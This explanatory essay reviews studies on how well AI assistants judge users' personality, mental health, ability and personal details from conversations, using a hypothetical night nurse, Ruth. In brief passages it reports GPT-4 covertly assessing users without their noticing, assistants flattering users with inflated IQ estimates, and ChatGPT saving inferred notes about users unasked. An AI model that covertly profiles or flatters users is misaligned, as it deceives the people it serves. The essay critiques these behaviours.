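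Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, tested ideas from Funder's model in three meta-analyses covering 44,178 people. Agreement between friends and the people they rated was 0.39 for agreeableness, 0.42 for neuroticism, and about 0.5 for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Agreement was much lower for strangers. Seeing someone often improved accuracy a little, but large gains required intimacy, particularly for traits that are hard to observe, such as emotional stability. This is why colleagues who share an office for years can remain poor judges of each other. Other people's ratings also predicted school results and job performance better than self-ratings did, which is another reason not to treat self-ratings as the truth.

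Researchers compared computers with human judges of personality before capable language models existed. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell's *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) used the Facebook Likes of people who had taken a 100-item personality questionnaire. The predictions of a statistical model trained on Likes had an average correlation of 0.56 with the questionnaire results, compared with 0.49 for judgments by the participants' Facebook friends. For comparison with other human judges, they used figures from Connelly and Ones, which were 0.27 for a work colleague, 0.45 for a friend, 0.50 for a family member and 0.58 for a spouse. They calculated that the model needed about 300 Likes to match a spouse.

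The comparison favoured the computer. Its makers had trained it on thousands of other people's self-reports, so it had learned how people with given Likes answer that questionnaire. The friends had no such training and filled in a version with only ten items. If friends judge some traits more accurately than the person does, scoring against self-report counts those judgments as errors. Youyou and colleagues did also test outside criteria, and the computer did well on several, including substance use. The 0.56 correlation was high for this kind of work. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni pooled studies of social media data in 2018 and found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

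### When the model sets out to learn about the person

A February 2024 experiment shows that accuracy depends heavily on getting people to reveal something about themselves. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz) randomly assigned 566 Americans to chat with one of three versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The first was told to get to know the user and rate their Big Five traits without revealing that it was rating them. The second was told to get to know the user as if they had just met. The third was told only "You are a helpful assistant." Some users were asked to chat as they would with a new acquaintance, and the rest to use the bot however they liked. After 15 messages each, the users filled in a 60-item questionnaire, and GPT-4 rated them from the transcript.

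The average correlation between the ratings and the questionnaires was 0.443 when GPT-4 had been trying to assess people, 0.218 when it had been getting to know them, and 0.117 when it had only been acting as an assistant. Among people who used the plain assistant as they liked, which is closest to what Ruth does, the average was 0.109, and no trait's correlation exceeded 0.193.

The same model rated the same kind of transcript every time, so the difference must come from what was in the conversations. In Funder's terms, the assessing bot got people to show relevant behaviour and the plain assistant didn't. Users were unlikely to notice the covert assessment, since they found it about as natural and pleasant as the getting-acquainted chat.

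These figures are dated. GPT-4 is several generations old, the prompts were simple, and Peters and colleagues called their results a lower bound. A current model would probably infer more from the same transcripts, but it is hard to guess how much more, because 15 messages about recipes or spreadsheets may not contain much information about character. Each of the six groups also had only about 94 people, so the correlation for any single trait in a group is uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction.

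*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, University of Tartu, 2026) tested more direct questioning by the model. Thirty-three people, mostly young and educated, each had 20 short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each of five traits. In one of the neuroticism chats, Gemini asked about a recent mistake and how the person had handled it. A second model then scored each person's 20 transcripts together, and the participants took a 50-item questionnaire. The correlations between the model's scores and the questionnaire scores were 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness.

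These estimates are rough because they come from only 33 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness and from 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion, so the ranking of the traits could easily change if the study were repeated.

Matšenas and colleagues also called the two methods "statistically equivalent" for three traits because the average scores didn't differ significantly, but that doesn't show equivalence. A small study will miss many real differences, as they concede for conscientiousness, and equal averages don't show that individuals got the right scores. In their results, for example, extraversion had the highest correlation but also a significant difference in averages, so the model was best at ranking people on a trait where it got the general level wrong.

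The strongest results so far come from a group centred on the University of Michigan. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models transcripts of people who had either said aloud whatever was on their minds or recorded short daily video diaries. The models had no examples or special training for the task, which is what "zero-shot" means. Their personality ratings agreed with people's self-reports about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings usually do, or better. Averaging the ratings of several models worked best, presumably because their separate errors partly cancelled out.

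The study described in the University of Michigan's press release *Say what's on your mind* covered a little over 160 people and did not test AI against their friends or family. It compared AI with figures from other studies of other people, which supports only the claim that AI's accuracy is in the same range. The release opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, and acknowledges only further down that the study did not test this.

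Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, went back to the diaries to look for signs of mental health problems. Each of 108 people had spent about a minute a day, for roughly two weeks, describing the day's most significant event, and six models rated the transcripts for traits such as negative emotion, detachment and lack of restraint. Averaged over the period, the ratings correlated with people's own daily reports at 0.42. The correlation was weaker, at 0.28, for how a given day differed from that person's usual. The ratings in every domain were also related to problems found in clinical interviews. Trainee psychologists conducted these interviews, so this comparison didn't rest on the participants' own ratings alone.

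Each person wrote only about 120 words a day in their diary, or roughly 1,800 words in total, and Ruth may well have typed more than that to her assistant by the end of April. But the diarists were asked to describe what had happened, who was there, how they had behaved and how they had felt, and hardly anyone includes all that when asking for help with an email.

### Conversations held for other reasons

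Models' predictions are less accurate when the conversation wasn't designed to let them judge someone. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with American adults from studies of how people cope with events such as illness or stress at work. A human interviewer had asked about recent emotional and social experiences. Four models, including GPT-5-Mini, tried to predict how 518 of the interviewees had scored on a ten-item personality questionnaire. The highest correlation between predicted and actual scores for any whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. For some traits, one model's correlations were slightly below zero.

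When Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-Mini three times on 50 of the interviews, however, it gave nearly the same trait scores each time, with reliabilities between 0.81 and 1.00. So if Ruth's assistant tells her on three different days that she avoids conflict, she has learned how it tends to answer but almost nothing about whether it is right.

The test was probably too hard on the models. Before passing on the transcripts, the researchers removed punctuation and "stopwords", the very common words that older text-analysis software discards. The standard English list in the software they used includes "I" and "not", so "I was not nervous" can become "nervous". The models were small or mid-sized, and their judgments were compared with a questionnaire that had only two items per trait, which makes it a noisy measure. The Michigan participants talked about recent events too, and the models did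 much better on them, so the low figures here may be due more to how the text was handled than to a lack of evidence in it. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), an earlier version of the work, found that the first 100 words of an interview were nearly useless, with most correlations below 0.06. With the first 1,000 words, correlations reached about 0.2 for two traits.

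Language models judge personality with middling accuracy from text meant for other readers. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reported an average correlation of 0.29 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reading Facebook updates. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four small models on yes-or-no judgments of each trait, using essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable, and none beat the best systems that predate language models, which are right about 60% of the time.

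Their review of earlier work includes one of the few direct comparisons with people, an experiment in which 155 Czech participants each wrote four short letters, including a complaint and an apology. Two outside raters and the participants' partners all judged the writers more accurately than GPT-4 did, though the partners had far more than the letters to go on. The review also covers *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, in which Piastra and Catellani asked GPT-4 how sure it was of each rating. Its stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, and asking for it made the ratings worse.

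Only a few studies have used what people actually typed to an assistant over weeks or months. *ChatGPT 4 and personality prediction*, a conference poster by Eslami, Cheetham and Valizadeh, is the most like Ruth's case, but it covered only 36 people, who had used ChatGPT for 12 weeks. GPT-4, told to act as a psychologist, rated them on five traits from what they had typed. Its ratings agreed with a short Persian questionnaire at 0.40 for neuroticism and between 0.03 and 0.20 for the other four traits. A strict correction for testing five traits lowers the usual significance threshold to 0.01, which even the neuroticism result (p = 0.015) would miss. GPT-4 also rated people with low scores too high and people with high scores too low.

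The largest study, *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026), from ETH Zurich, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people, who also took a personality test. The researchers trained a program to sort users into three classes on each trait, and in several cases it beat random guessing. The most prominent result was for extraversion, where conversations about relationships and personal reflection improved accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline.

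The 44% improvement is relative to the baseline, not a gain of 44 percentage points. If the three classes are equally common, guessing is right 33% of the time, and a 44% improvement raises that to 48%, a gain of 15 points. The program would still be wrong about slightly more than half of the users. If the classes are unequal and the baseline is 42%, the same relative improvement raises accuracy to about 60%.

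News coverage emphasized the top of the range. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reported accuracy of up to 61%, with the best results for agreeableness and emotional stability and poor ones for conscientiousness. That would be nearly twice the accuracy of random guessing among three equal classes. But if 55% of people fell in the middle class for some trait, 61% would be only six points better than always guessing that class.

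Cögendez and colleagues were measuring a privacy risk, that someone who got hold of chat logs could learn about the users from them. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on users whose personality scores they already knew. Their result shows that ordinary chats carry some information about personality, mostly when people talk about their lives. They didn't test ChatGPT's descriptions of its users, whether or not users ask for them. Those descriptions could be less accurate, because nobody has trained ChatGPT on users' test scores, or more accurate, because it is far better than RoBERTa at interpreting text.

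Across these studies, no trait was consistently the easiest for models to judge. Extraversion was the most accurately judged trait in the Tartu study, but accuracy for it was near zero in the 12-week sample. Conscientiousness was judged best in the interviews, but the ETH program had trouble with it. Di Cursi and colleagues found neuroticism hard to detect, yet it was the only trait GPT-4 detected in the 12-week sample. Some of this variation is noise from small samples, and some must come from the material, since people reveal different things in a diary than in a request for code. People can judge extraversion more easily than neuroticism, but we can't yet assume the same of an assistant.

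### From correlations to hits

A correlation describes a whole group of people, and Ruth wants to know about herself. Suppose that the assistant's ratings and the criterion follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that each has a bell curve and the relation between them is a straight line plus random scatter. Then the chance that the assistant puts someone on the correct side of average is

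1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the angle in radians.

The formula can be derived geometrically. Suppose *A* is the rating, measured in standard deviations from the average. The criterion is then *rA* + √(1 − *r*²)*B*, where *B* is random scatter unrelated to *A*. If each person is plotted as a point with coordinates *A* and *B*, the points form a round cloud, so a person is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The rating is above average on one side of a line through the centre, and the criterion is above average on one side of another such line. The angle between the two lines is arccos(*r*). The rating and the criterion fall on opposite sides of average only in the two wedges between the lines, which take up arccos(*r*)/π of all directions. Subtracting that fraction from 1 gives the formula.

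| Judge and material | r with self-report | Correct side of average |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-4 as a plain assistant, free use (Peters and colleagues) | 0.11 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini on interviews, best trait (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.25 | 58% |
| Six models on diaries, mental health (Ringwald and colleagues) | 0.42 | 64% |
| GPT-4 covertly assessing the user (Peters and colleagues) | 0.44 | 65% |
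| Friends, agreeableness to extraversion (Connelly and Ones) | 0.39 to 0.51 | 63% to 67% |
| Gemini after 20 guided chats, best trait (Matšenas and colleagues) | 0.58 | 70% |

A value of 0.2 gives about 56%, 0.4 about 63% and 0.6 about 70%. Friends, who have known the person for years, are wrong about a third of the time on this measure. Part of that error is noise in the questionnaires, which no judge could predict.

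Many of the errors concern people close to the average, for whom being placed on the wrong side hardly matters. But assistants seldom tell people they are slightly above average in neuroticism. They say "You're anxious", which suggests a level far above average. Suppose an assistant rates Ruth two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people. If its ratings correlate with the criterion at 0.4, the best estimate of her real position is 0.8 standard deviations above average. She has an 81% chance of being above average at all and a 30% chance of being among the most anxious tenth of people. With a correlation of 0.11, the value for ordinary assistant use in 2024, those chances fall to 59% and 14%. For someone picked at random they are 50% and 10%, so the rating would have added very little.

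### Group differences and one person

A clear difference between groups can be nearly useless for judging an individual. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), Sehgal, Folk and colleagues collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. The participants had filled in the PHQ-8, a short questionnaire about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, and 195 of them scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms.

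As a group, those 195 used ChatGPT differently from the others. Mental health was the subject of 5.7% of their conversations, compared with 3.1% for the others. In a sample weighted toward health topics, they sought support in 11.3% of conversations, compared with 5.3%. They also used "I" and "me" more and held a larger share of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Most of these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

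The differences between the groups are also small compared with the variation inside each group. The largest, in support-seeking, was 0.46 standard deviations. If both groups followed bell curves, a randomly chosen person with a high score would seek more support than a randomly chosen person with a low score only 63% of the time. Sehgal and colleagues also trained a program to pick out the high scorers from their language. Given one person from each group, it ranked the pair correctly 59% of the time.

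At its default setting, the program had a precision of 0.341 and a recall of 0.487. Among these 766 people, it would flag about 279, of whom 95 have high scores, and miss the other 100 high scorers. About 34% of the people it flagged would have high scores, compared with 25% of the whole sample. It would classify about 63% of people correctly, while a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 75%. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that chat histories should not be used for screening. Their program used word counts, and the results from the Michigan diaries suggest that a modern language model reading whole conversations might do better.

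Ruth would fit part of the pattern. She works nights, so many of her chats probably fall between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., when the study found more chats among people with symptoms of depression. Sehgal and colleagues list shift work among the other possible explanations. An assistant that remembered her job would have reason to ignore the hour of her chats.

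## How accurately can ability be judged from requests for help?

Ability is hard to judge from requests for help because a chat with an assistant seldom contains an answer that the user worked out alone. The derivation taken as evidence of Ruth's gift for mathematics, for example, may not have been her own work. Ability should otherwise be easier to judge than character, since a statistics problem has a right answer.

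### What the log leaves out

People ask for help with what they can't yet do. Suppose Ruth is the nurse her ward calls when nobody else can find a vein. She has never needed to ask about that, so her log contains forty questions about her statistics course and none about finding veins. An assistant that relied on the log would see plenty of confusion about statistics and no sign that she is excellent at her job.

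Other features of the log make people look more able than they are. After a few weeks of explanations, Ruth will write "sampling distribution" because the assistant does. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) points out that anyone can also paste in a question full of jargon from the web. And when a correct answer appears in a chat with a student, the assistant has usually supplied a good part of it. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) classified a general-purpose assistant's replies to students and found that more than 95% either explained the material or solved the problem, while hints were rare.

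"Ability" also covers several things that need different evidence. Ruth has knowledge if she can say what variance measures, and skill if she can derive a variance she hasn't seen before. Psychologists infer general intelligence from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and an IQ score compares a person with others of the same age. "You have a gift for mathematics" is a claim about Ruth's potential, which is how far she would get with good teaching and enough time.

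### How tutoring software estimates mastery

Tutoring programs avoid much of this difficulty because they set the questions and mark the answers. A common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, dates to work by Corbett and Anderson in the mid-1990s. It assumes a student either has or hasn't mastered a skill, and it updates the probability of mastery after each answer. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) lists the quantities the method needs. The prior, *p*, is the probability that the student had mastered the skill before answering. The slip rate, *s*, is the chance that someone who has mastered it gets the answer wrong, and the guess rate, *g*, is the chance that someone who hasn't gets it right.

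After a correct answer, the probability of mastery becomes

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*],

and after a wrong one it becomes

*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)].

Suppose the prior is 0.4, the slip rate 0.1 and the guess rate 0.2. Out of 100 students, 40 have mastered the skill, and 36 of them answer correctly. Of the 60 who haven't, 12 also answer correctly. A correct answer therefore raises the probability of mastery from 0.4 to 36/48, or 0.75. Wrong answers come from 4 students who have mastered the skill and 48 who haven't, so a wrong answer lowers the probability to 4/52, or about 0.08.

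Now suppose the students have an assistant's help, and those who haven't mastered the skill get the right answer 80% of the time. The first group still gives 36 correct answers, but the second now gives 48. A correct answer raises the probability of mastery only to 36/84, or about 0.43.

| Conditions | Guess rate | Mastery after a correct answer | Mastery after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
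| With an assistant's help | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Help would probably reduce slips too, but this would make little difference. Even if students who had mastered the skill never slipped, a correct answer with help would raise the probability of mastery only to 0.45. At a slip rate of 0.1, a student would need 13 correct answers in a row with help to provide as much evidence of mastery as one correct answer without it.

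The guess rate of 0.8 is an illustration, but tutoring researchers treat help as a reason to doubt what an answer shows about a student's ability. *StanBKT* (2026) describes a 2008 study of reading software in which help sped up learning and also altered the guess rate, which changed students' immediate results. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which presents a dataset of students' work, tells language models in a prompt that if a student used a hint or saw the answer, the recorded answer "may not reflect true mastery".

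Knowledge tracing also allows for learning by adding, after each answer, a chance that the student has just acquired the skill. *BEAGLE* (2026), which uses the method to simulate learners, sets that chance at 0.25, so a 0.75 probability that the student has the skill would rise to 0.81 before the next question. The standard version uses the same learning rate for every student on a given skill, so it doesn't measure who learns fast. A tutoring program using it couldn't find out whether Ruth is gifted, even with thousands of marked answers.

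Newer systems take their evidence from what students type in a tutoring dialogue, and *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reviews this work. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) used one that predicts whether a student will answer the tutor's next question correctly. Given one correct and one incorrect student turn, it would rate the correct one as more likely to be correct 76% of the time. That accuracy is useful, but a language model played the students, and the tutor posed a task at each step, which an ordinary assistant doesn't do.

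### Chats with AI, exams without it

One university course provides a good test of how much ordinary chats reveal about a student's ability. *The StudyChat Dataset* (McNichols, Ikram and Lan, 2025) contains conversations between a copy of ChatGPT and 203 students who agreed to be recorded while taking an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The students could use the chatbot however they liked on programming assignments, then sat exams without it.

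McNichols and colleagues found that students' earlier marks explained about 17% of the variance in their next mark. Adding the number of messages students had sent to a chatbot raised that by only one or two percentage points. Adding counts of eight types of message, such as requests for code and questions about concepts, raised it by six or seven points. However, none of these improvements was statistically significant, and extra predictors always improve a model's fit to the data it was fitted on. The researchers suspected that their more detailed models were fitting noise.

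On the first exam of the spring term, the students who used the chatbot most scored highest. They averaged 88.1%, compared with 81.0% for the middle group and 77.8% for the tenth of students who used it least. The result was only borderline significant, and keen students may do more of everything. Still, an assistant that took Ruth's forty questions as a sign that she was struggling could easily be mistaking a strong student for a weak one.

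The type of help may matter more than the amount. In the autumn term, students who often had the chatbot write their reports averaged about 84% on the exams, compared with about 89% for those who asked it questions about coding. The two groups got similar marks on assignments done with its help. The gap in exam marks may be due to chance, but it is what we would expect to see if help conceals differences in skill.

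A later analysis of the same data found even less. In *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance*, Dong, Buchakjian-Tweedy and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 175 students' overall assignment marks from 14 features of their chats, including message length, vocabulary range and how often they asked for examples. The best program was off by 3.02 points on average, compared with 3.14 for predicting the median mark for every student, and the difference was within the margin of error. For exam marks, the corresponding errors were 6.91 and 6.95.

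The assignment marks varied little, with 91% of the students scoring above 90, so there was little to predict. The program did worst on the lowest-scoring quarter of students, for whom a judgment would have been most useful. It missed their marks by 7.3 points on average, mostly by rating them too high, because nearly all its predictions were close to the usual mark. But Dong and colleagues used only counts and ratios. A language model that read the conversations and could tell a good question from a confused one might do better.

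### Reading a user's level from the text

Several studies have used language models to judge users' ability from their requests. The largest, *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025), covers 25,033 conversations from June 2024 with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. GPT-4 Turbo read only the users' messages and labelled 64% of users novices in the subject they were discussing. It then read only the assistant's replies and inferred what level of user they seemed to be written for. This level was higher than the one inferred from the user's messages in 57% of conversations, and lower in 4%.

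Nobody tested what these users knew, so the study can't show which side described them more accurately. The labelling instructions also made it easy to label users as novices, because they defined a novice partly as someone who may ask vague or general questions, which a cardiologist in a hurry may also do. When Palta and colleagues checked a sample of the labels by hand, they reduced the five levels to three because people found it very hard to tell five apart.

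Messages between colleagues should be better evidence, since colleagues answer questions as well as ask them. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, gave seven models more than seven years of a company's Slack messages and had them estimate how well people knew particular tools and concepts. Twenty-seven people rated their own knowledge of the same items from 0 to 100. The models' average errors ranged from 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33 for GPT-4o.

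Watanabe and Ishimaru don't compare these errors with those of a constant guess. If the self-ratings had been spread evenly over the scale, a program that always answered 50 would have missed by 25 points on average, so the best model may have done slightly better than that and the worst clearly worse. The models chose the items for people to rate, so the study couldn't detect expertise that the models had overlooked.

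### Checking the guesses against a test

*RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2026) is a stronger study because it measured knowledge directly. It collected 515 conversations between online participants and a shopping chatbot. Participants first judged 30 statements about a type of product (bicycles, laptops, cameras, running shoes or smartwatches) as true or false. People in the lowest fifth of scores counted as novices, people in the top fifth as experts, and everyone else as intermediate. After the test, each participant read a short story about somebody's needs, such as photographing birds in flight, and had to identify the product that fitted those needs.

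Language models then read the conversations and chose one of the three levels. The most accurate, a small model trained on 310 of the conversations, was right 52% of the time. The best model without this training was right 49% of the time. Always answering "intermediate" would have been more accurate than any of the models, because the levels were defined so that about 60% of people were intermediate.

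Accuracy can understate what the models detected, because a model can score well by never answering "novice" or "expert". Kostric and colleagues therefore also used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each level and gives the three levels equal weight. The best model scored 0.38. Always answering "intermediate" would score about 0.25, and assigning the labels at random in their true proportions would score about 0.33. The models therefore detected some differences in ability, but very little.

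The trained model put most people in the middle, so it missed many novices and experts. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, spread its answers more evenly and was mostly off by one level. The instructions may have handicapped both models by describing an expert in absolute terms, as someone who uses technical knowledge independently, while the test ranked people against each other. Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, the other model tested without extra training, are also much less capable than the assistants people use in late 2026.

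The differences the models had to detect were small. Experts mentioned about nine specific product features per conversation and novices about seven, but experts also wrote more, so a talkative novice could easily resemble a terse expert. Features made up 63% of the needs experts expressed and 60% of those novices expressed.

RecQuest also compared what people knew with what they thought they knew, and found only a weak correlation. Many people who called themselves intermediate or expert did badly on the test. Kostric and colleagues tried to show which measure was better by looking at who found the right product. People the test classed as experts succeeded slightly more often than those it classed as novices (40% vs. 36%). Self-described experts succeeded less often than self-described novices (36% vs. 44%).

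They take this as evidence of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill overestimate themselves. The samples are too small to support that conclusion. With roughly 100 people in each test-based group, a gap of four or five points could easily arise by chance, and success depended far more on the product, ranging from 29% for cameras to 68% for bicycles. A better reason to prefer the test is that it measured what people knew about bicycles and cameras instead of relying on their own estimates.

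### What typing adds

In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), forty students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business while it recorded every keystroke. For each question, they rated their own expertise from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). GPT-4.1 then estimated the rating from the question's wording and from the student's pauses, speed and corrections while typing, which a transcript doesn't show. Students who rated themselves higher typed technical terms faster and more evenly.

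GPT-4.1's estimates differed from the student's rating by an average of 0.40 of a level when it had both the wording of the request and the student's typing, 0.49 with the wording alone, and 0.79 with the typing alone. Wording could lead it to underestimate a student. One student who claimed expert knowledge wrote, "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling", and GPT-4.1 took the broad request for a novice's. Typing could lead it to overestimate a student. It rated a self-described beginner in chemistry as proficient because the student typed fluently.

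Park and colleagues report 66% less error than the best earlier method, which was off by 1.16 levels. That method was a weak baseline. Just over half of the ratings were "novice", and a program that always answered "novice" would have been off by only 0.95 levels.

ExPerT also had a large advantage because GPT-4.1 received, along with each question, ten others from the same student with the student's own ratings. It used these examples. Its explanation for one estimate cited a baseline of "Beginner" set by the student's previous questions, and its errors were larger when the ten examples came from other students. So the system was partly repeating what students had already said about themselves, which is closer to a grounded claim than to a judgment. It would also repeat any mistakes in the self-ratings, which nobody compared with the students' actual knowledge.

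Typing data can also be misleading. Park and colleagues note that tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can change how a person types.

### Asking the user

An assistant can also find out more before judging. Cao and Huang first had GPT-4o judge a user's level from a single exam question, repeating each judgment five times, with questions from two collections. They measured agreement between the runs with kappa, which is 0 when answers agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Simple prompting gave kappas of 0.41 and 0.31. Some more elaborate methods reached 0.7 on one collection, but mainly because they answered "unknown" around 90% of the time, a sensible answer to give from an exam question alone.

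The researchers' own system, PASSING, asks the user an average of 1.2 questions before judging their ability. It identified the right level 77% to 87% of the time with simulated users and 56% to 77% of the time with real people. Methods that didn't ask questions were right 16% to 22% of the time.

The comparison favors PASSING. Cao and Huang assigned each participant one of five levels to play and a list of the concepts that someone at that level would know. The exam question was the same at every level, so its wording couldn't reveal the level, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time. Real users choose their own questions, which must reveal something about their ability. The human results show that a short exchange can reveal the level a person is playing, but not whether it would work as well on what people really know. People who overrate themselves would presumably do so in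 their replies too, unless the assistant asked something with a right answer.

### IQ, job performance and talent

People also ask for much bolder judgments, such as an estimate of their IQ. In *ChatGPT Knows Your IQ*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, Besworks tried a prompt from Reddit that told ChatGPT to act as a veteran psychometrician and "from our past exchanges estimate my IQ". The prompt also asked for three strengths and an inspiring close, which does little to encourage a sober answer. ChatGPT said that no text exchange could replace a standardised test, but still gave an estimate based on qualities such as "clarity of thought" and "deep self-reflection".

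Nobody appears to have published a comparison of such estimates with the same people's IQ test scores. None of the studies above checked a model's judgment against job performance or later achievement. The accuracy of these estimates is therefore unknown, and the high ones are especially doubtful because assistants tend to flatter people.

Any test of an assistant's estimates of ability would need a simple baseline. For IQ, the baseline could be to guess 100 for everyone. IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if scores follow a bell curve, that guess would be off by 12 points on average. An assistant whose estimates missed by more than that would be less accurate than the baseline, even if it seemed to have read the conversations closely.

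Users can't check the number by asking themselves whether it sounds right. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) asked people how many out of 100 others of their age and gender they would beat on an intelligence test. Among 3,688 people, the correlation between their answers and their measured IQ was 0.23. If both measures follow bell curves, people's own estimates would put them on the correct side of average about 57% of the time, and so would an assistant that always agreed with them.

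The conversations also lack the conditions that make an IQ test work, where everyone answers comparable questions under the same rules and without help. Ruth's log contains whatever problems her course set, solved with an unknown amount of help, and the assistant can't compare her with people who faced the same problems.

### What scored work could support

If Ruth wanted, an assistant could collect better evidence by setting her four new problems on the variance of a distribution, giving no hints, and marking her answers. Suppose she gets three right and one wrong. With the same prior, slip and guess rates as before, and ignoring anything she learns during the test, the probability that she has mastered the skill rises from 0.4 to 0.88. If the assistant helped her throughout, and the guess rate were 0.8, the same results would lower the probability from 0.4 to 0.32, because with that much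 help three right answers are weaker evidence that she has mastered the skill than one wrong answer is that she hasn't.

A memory note would have to record the conditions as well as the result. For example, "Solved 3 of 4 new variance problems without help, 12 November" is more useful than "good at statistics". Stronger claims about the user's ability need other kinds of evidence as well as more results like this one.

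| Claim about Ruth | Scored work that could support it |
|---|---|
| "You understand what variance measures." | Several correct answers without help, to questions worded differently from her course notes |
| "You can derive variances on your own." | New derivations, without help, on more than one day |
| "You're ahead of most people on your course." | The same test, taken under the same conditions by her classmates |
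| "You learn statistics quickly." | Tests before and after the same teaching, with her classmates' progress for comparison |
| "Your IQ is about 125." | A standardised intelligence test, since marks in one subject are not enough |
| "You have a gift for mathematics." | Fast progress in several branches of the subject, plus evidence that such progress predicts later achievement |

Even the first two claims assume that Ruth worked alone. An assistant can withhold its own help, but it can't see whether she is using a textbook or another chatbot.

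## How much of a remembered profile did the user reveal?

Checking whether Ruth is anxious or good at statistics takes a questionnaire or a test, but anyone with her chat log can check whether she told her assistant so. A claim can pass one check and fail the other. If the assistant tells her that she drinks a lot of coffee, it may well be right, since many night nurses do, but Ruth has never mentioned coffee. The log gives good support for "You work nights", but the claim is false if she moved to days last week without saying so.

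A claim about a user is over-inferred if what the user revealed doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. An assistant that guesses whatever is common among people like Ruth will often be right about her, but little of its profile will come from what she revealed.

### Unsaid but true

Models can often work out things that people only hint at. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred personal attributes from conversations about mental health, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 attributes. Accuracy was above 90% for marital status but only 39.6% for how often people received social or emotional support. With three guesses per attribute, overall accuracy rose to 94.3%. The first-guess figures are more relevant to an assistant that tells a user she has nobody to talk to, because it makes only one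 guess.

*Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki and Tahara, 2026) studied 15 Japanese people who had used the paid version of ChatGPT for more than six months. Each participant gave ChatGPT a prompt listing 18 attributes, from name to personality. For each attribute, ChatGPT had to report separately what the user had explicitly stated and what it had inferred. The participants rated both from 1 (not correct) to 6 (correct). With GPT-5.2 Thinking, 76% of what ChatGPT reported as stated and 72% of what it inferred scored 5 or 6.

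Only half of the facts about where people came from scored high, when nearly all should have if ChatGPT had been repeating what people told it. Some users may have given low scores because of the wording, but some of the supposed facts were probably guesses, so any claim by ChatGPT that a user told it something also needs checking against the log.

ChatGPT inferred a personality and a set of values for all 15 people, including seven for whom it had listed no stated fact about personality. But it declined to infer a place of origin for seven of the 15 and a gender for six. A wrong description of personality is harder for a user to spot than a wrong birthplace, so the 15 people's ratings of their own portraits are weak evidence that the portraits were accurate.

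### Notes that ChatGPT saved by itself

Dash and colleagues audited 2,050 saved notes from 80 regular ChatGPT users who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Only 65 of the users had notes. To see whether the user or ChatGPT had initiated each note, the researchers searched the message before it for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages contained such a phrase, so ChatGPT had created 96% of the notes without a detected request.

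That share may be a little high, because the search terms the researchers list are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a similar study of ChatGPT logs, also searches for requests in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. Even an unrequested note can repeat exactly what the user said.

GPT-4o sorted the notes and labeled 52% of them as containing something about the user's mental state. Of these, 73% recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and 14% (about 7% of all notes) recorded an emotion. The mental-state label was broad enough to cover a note that the user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was.

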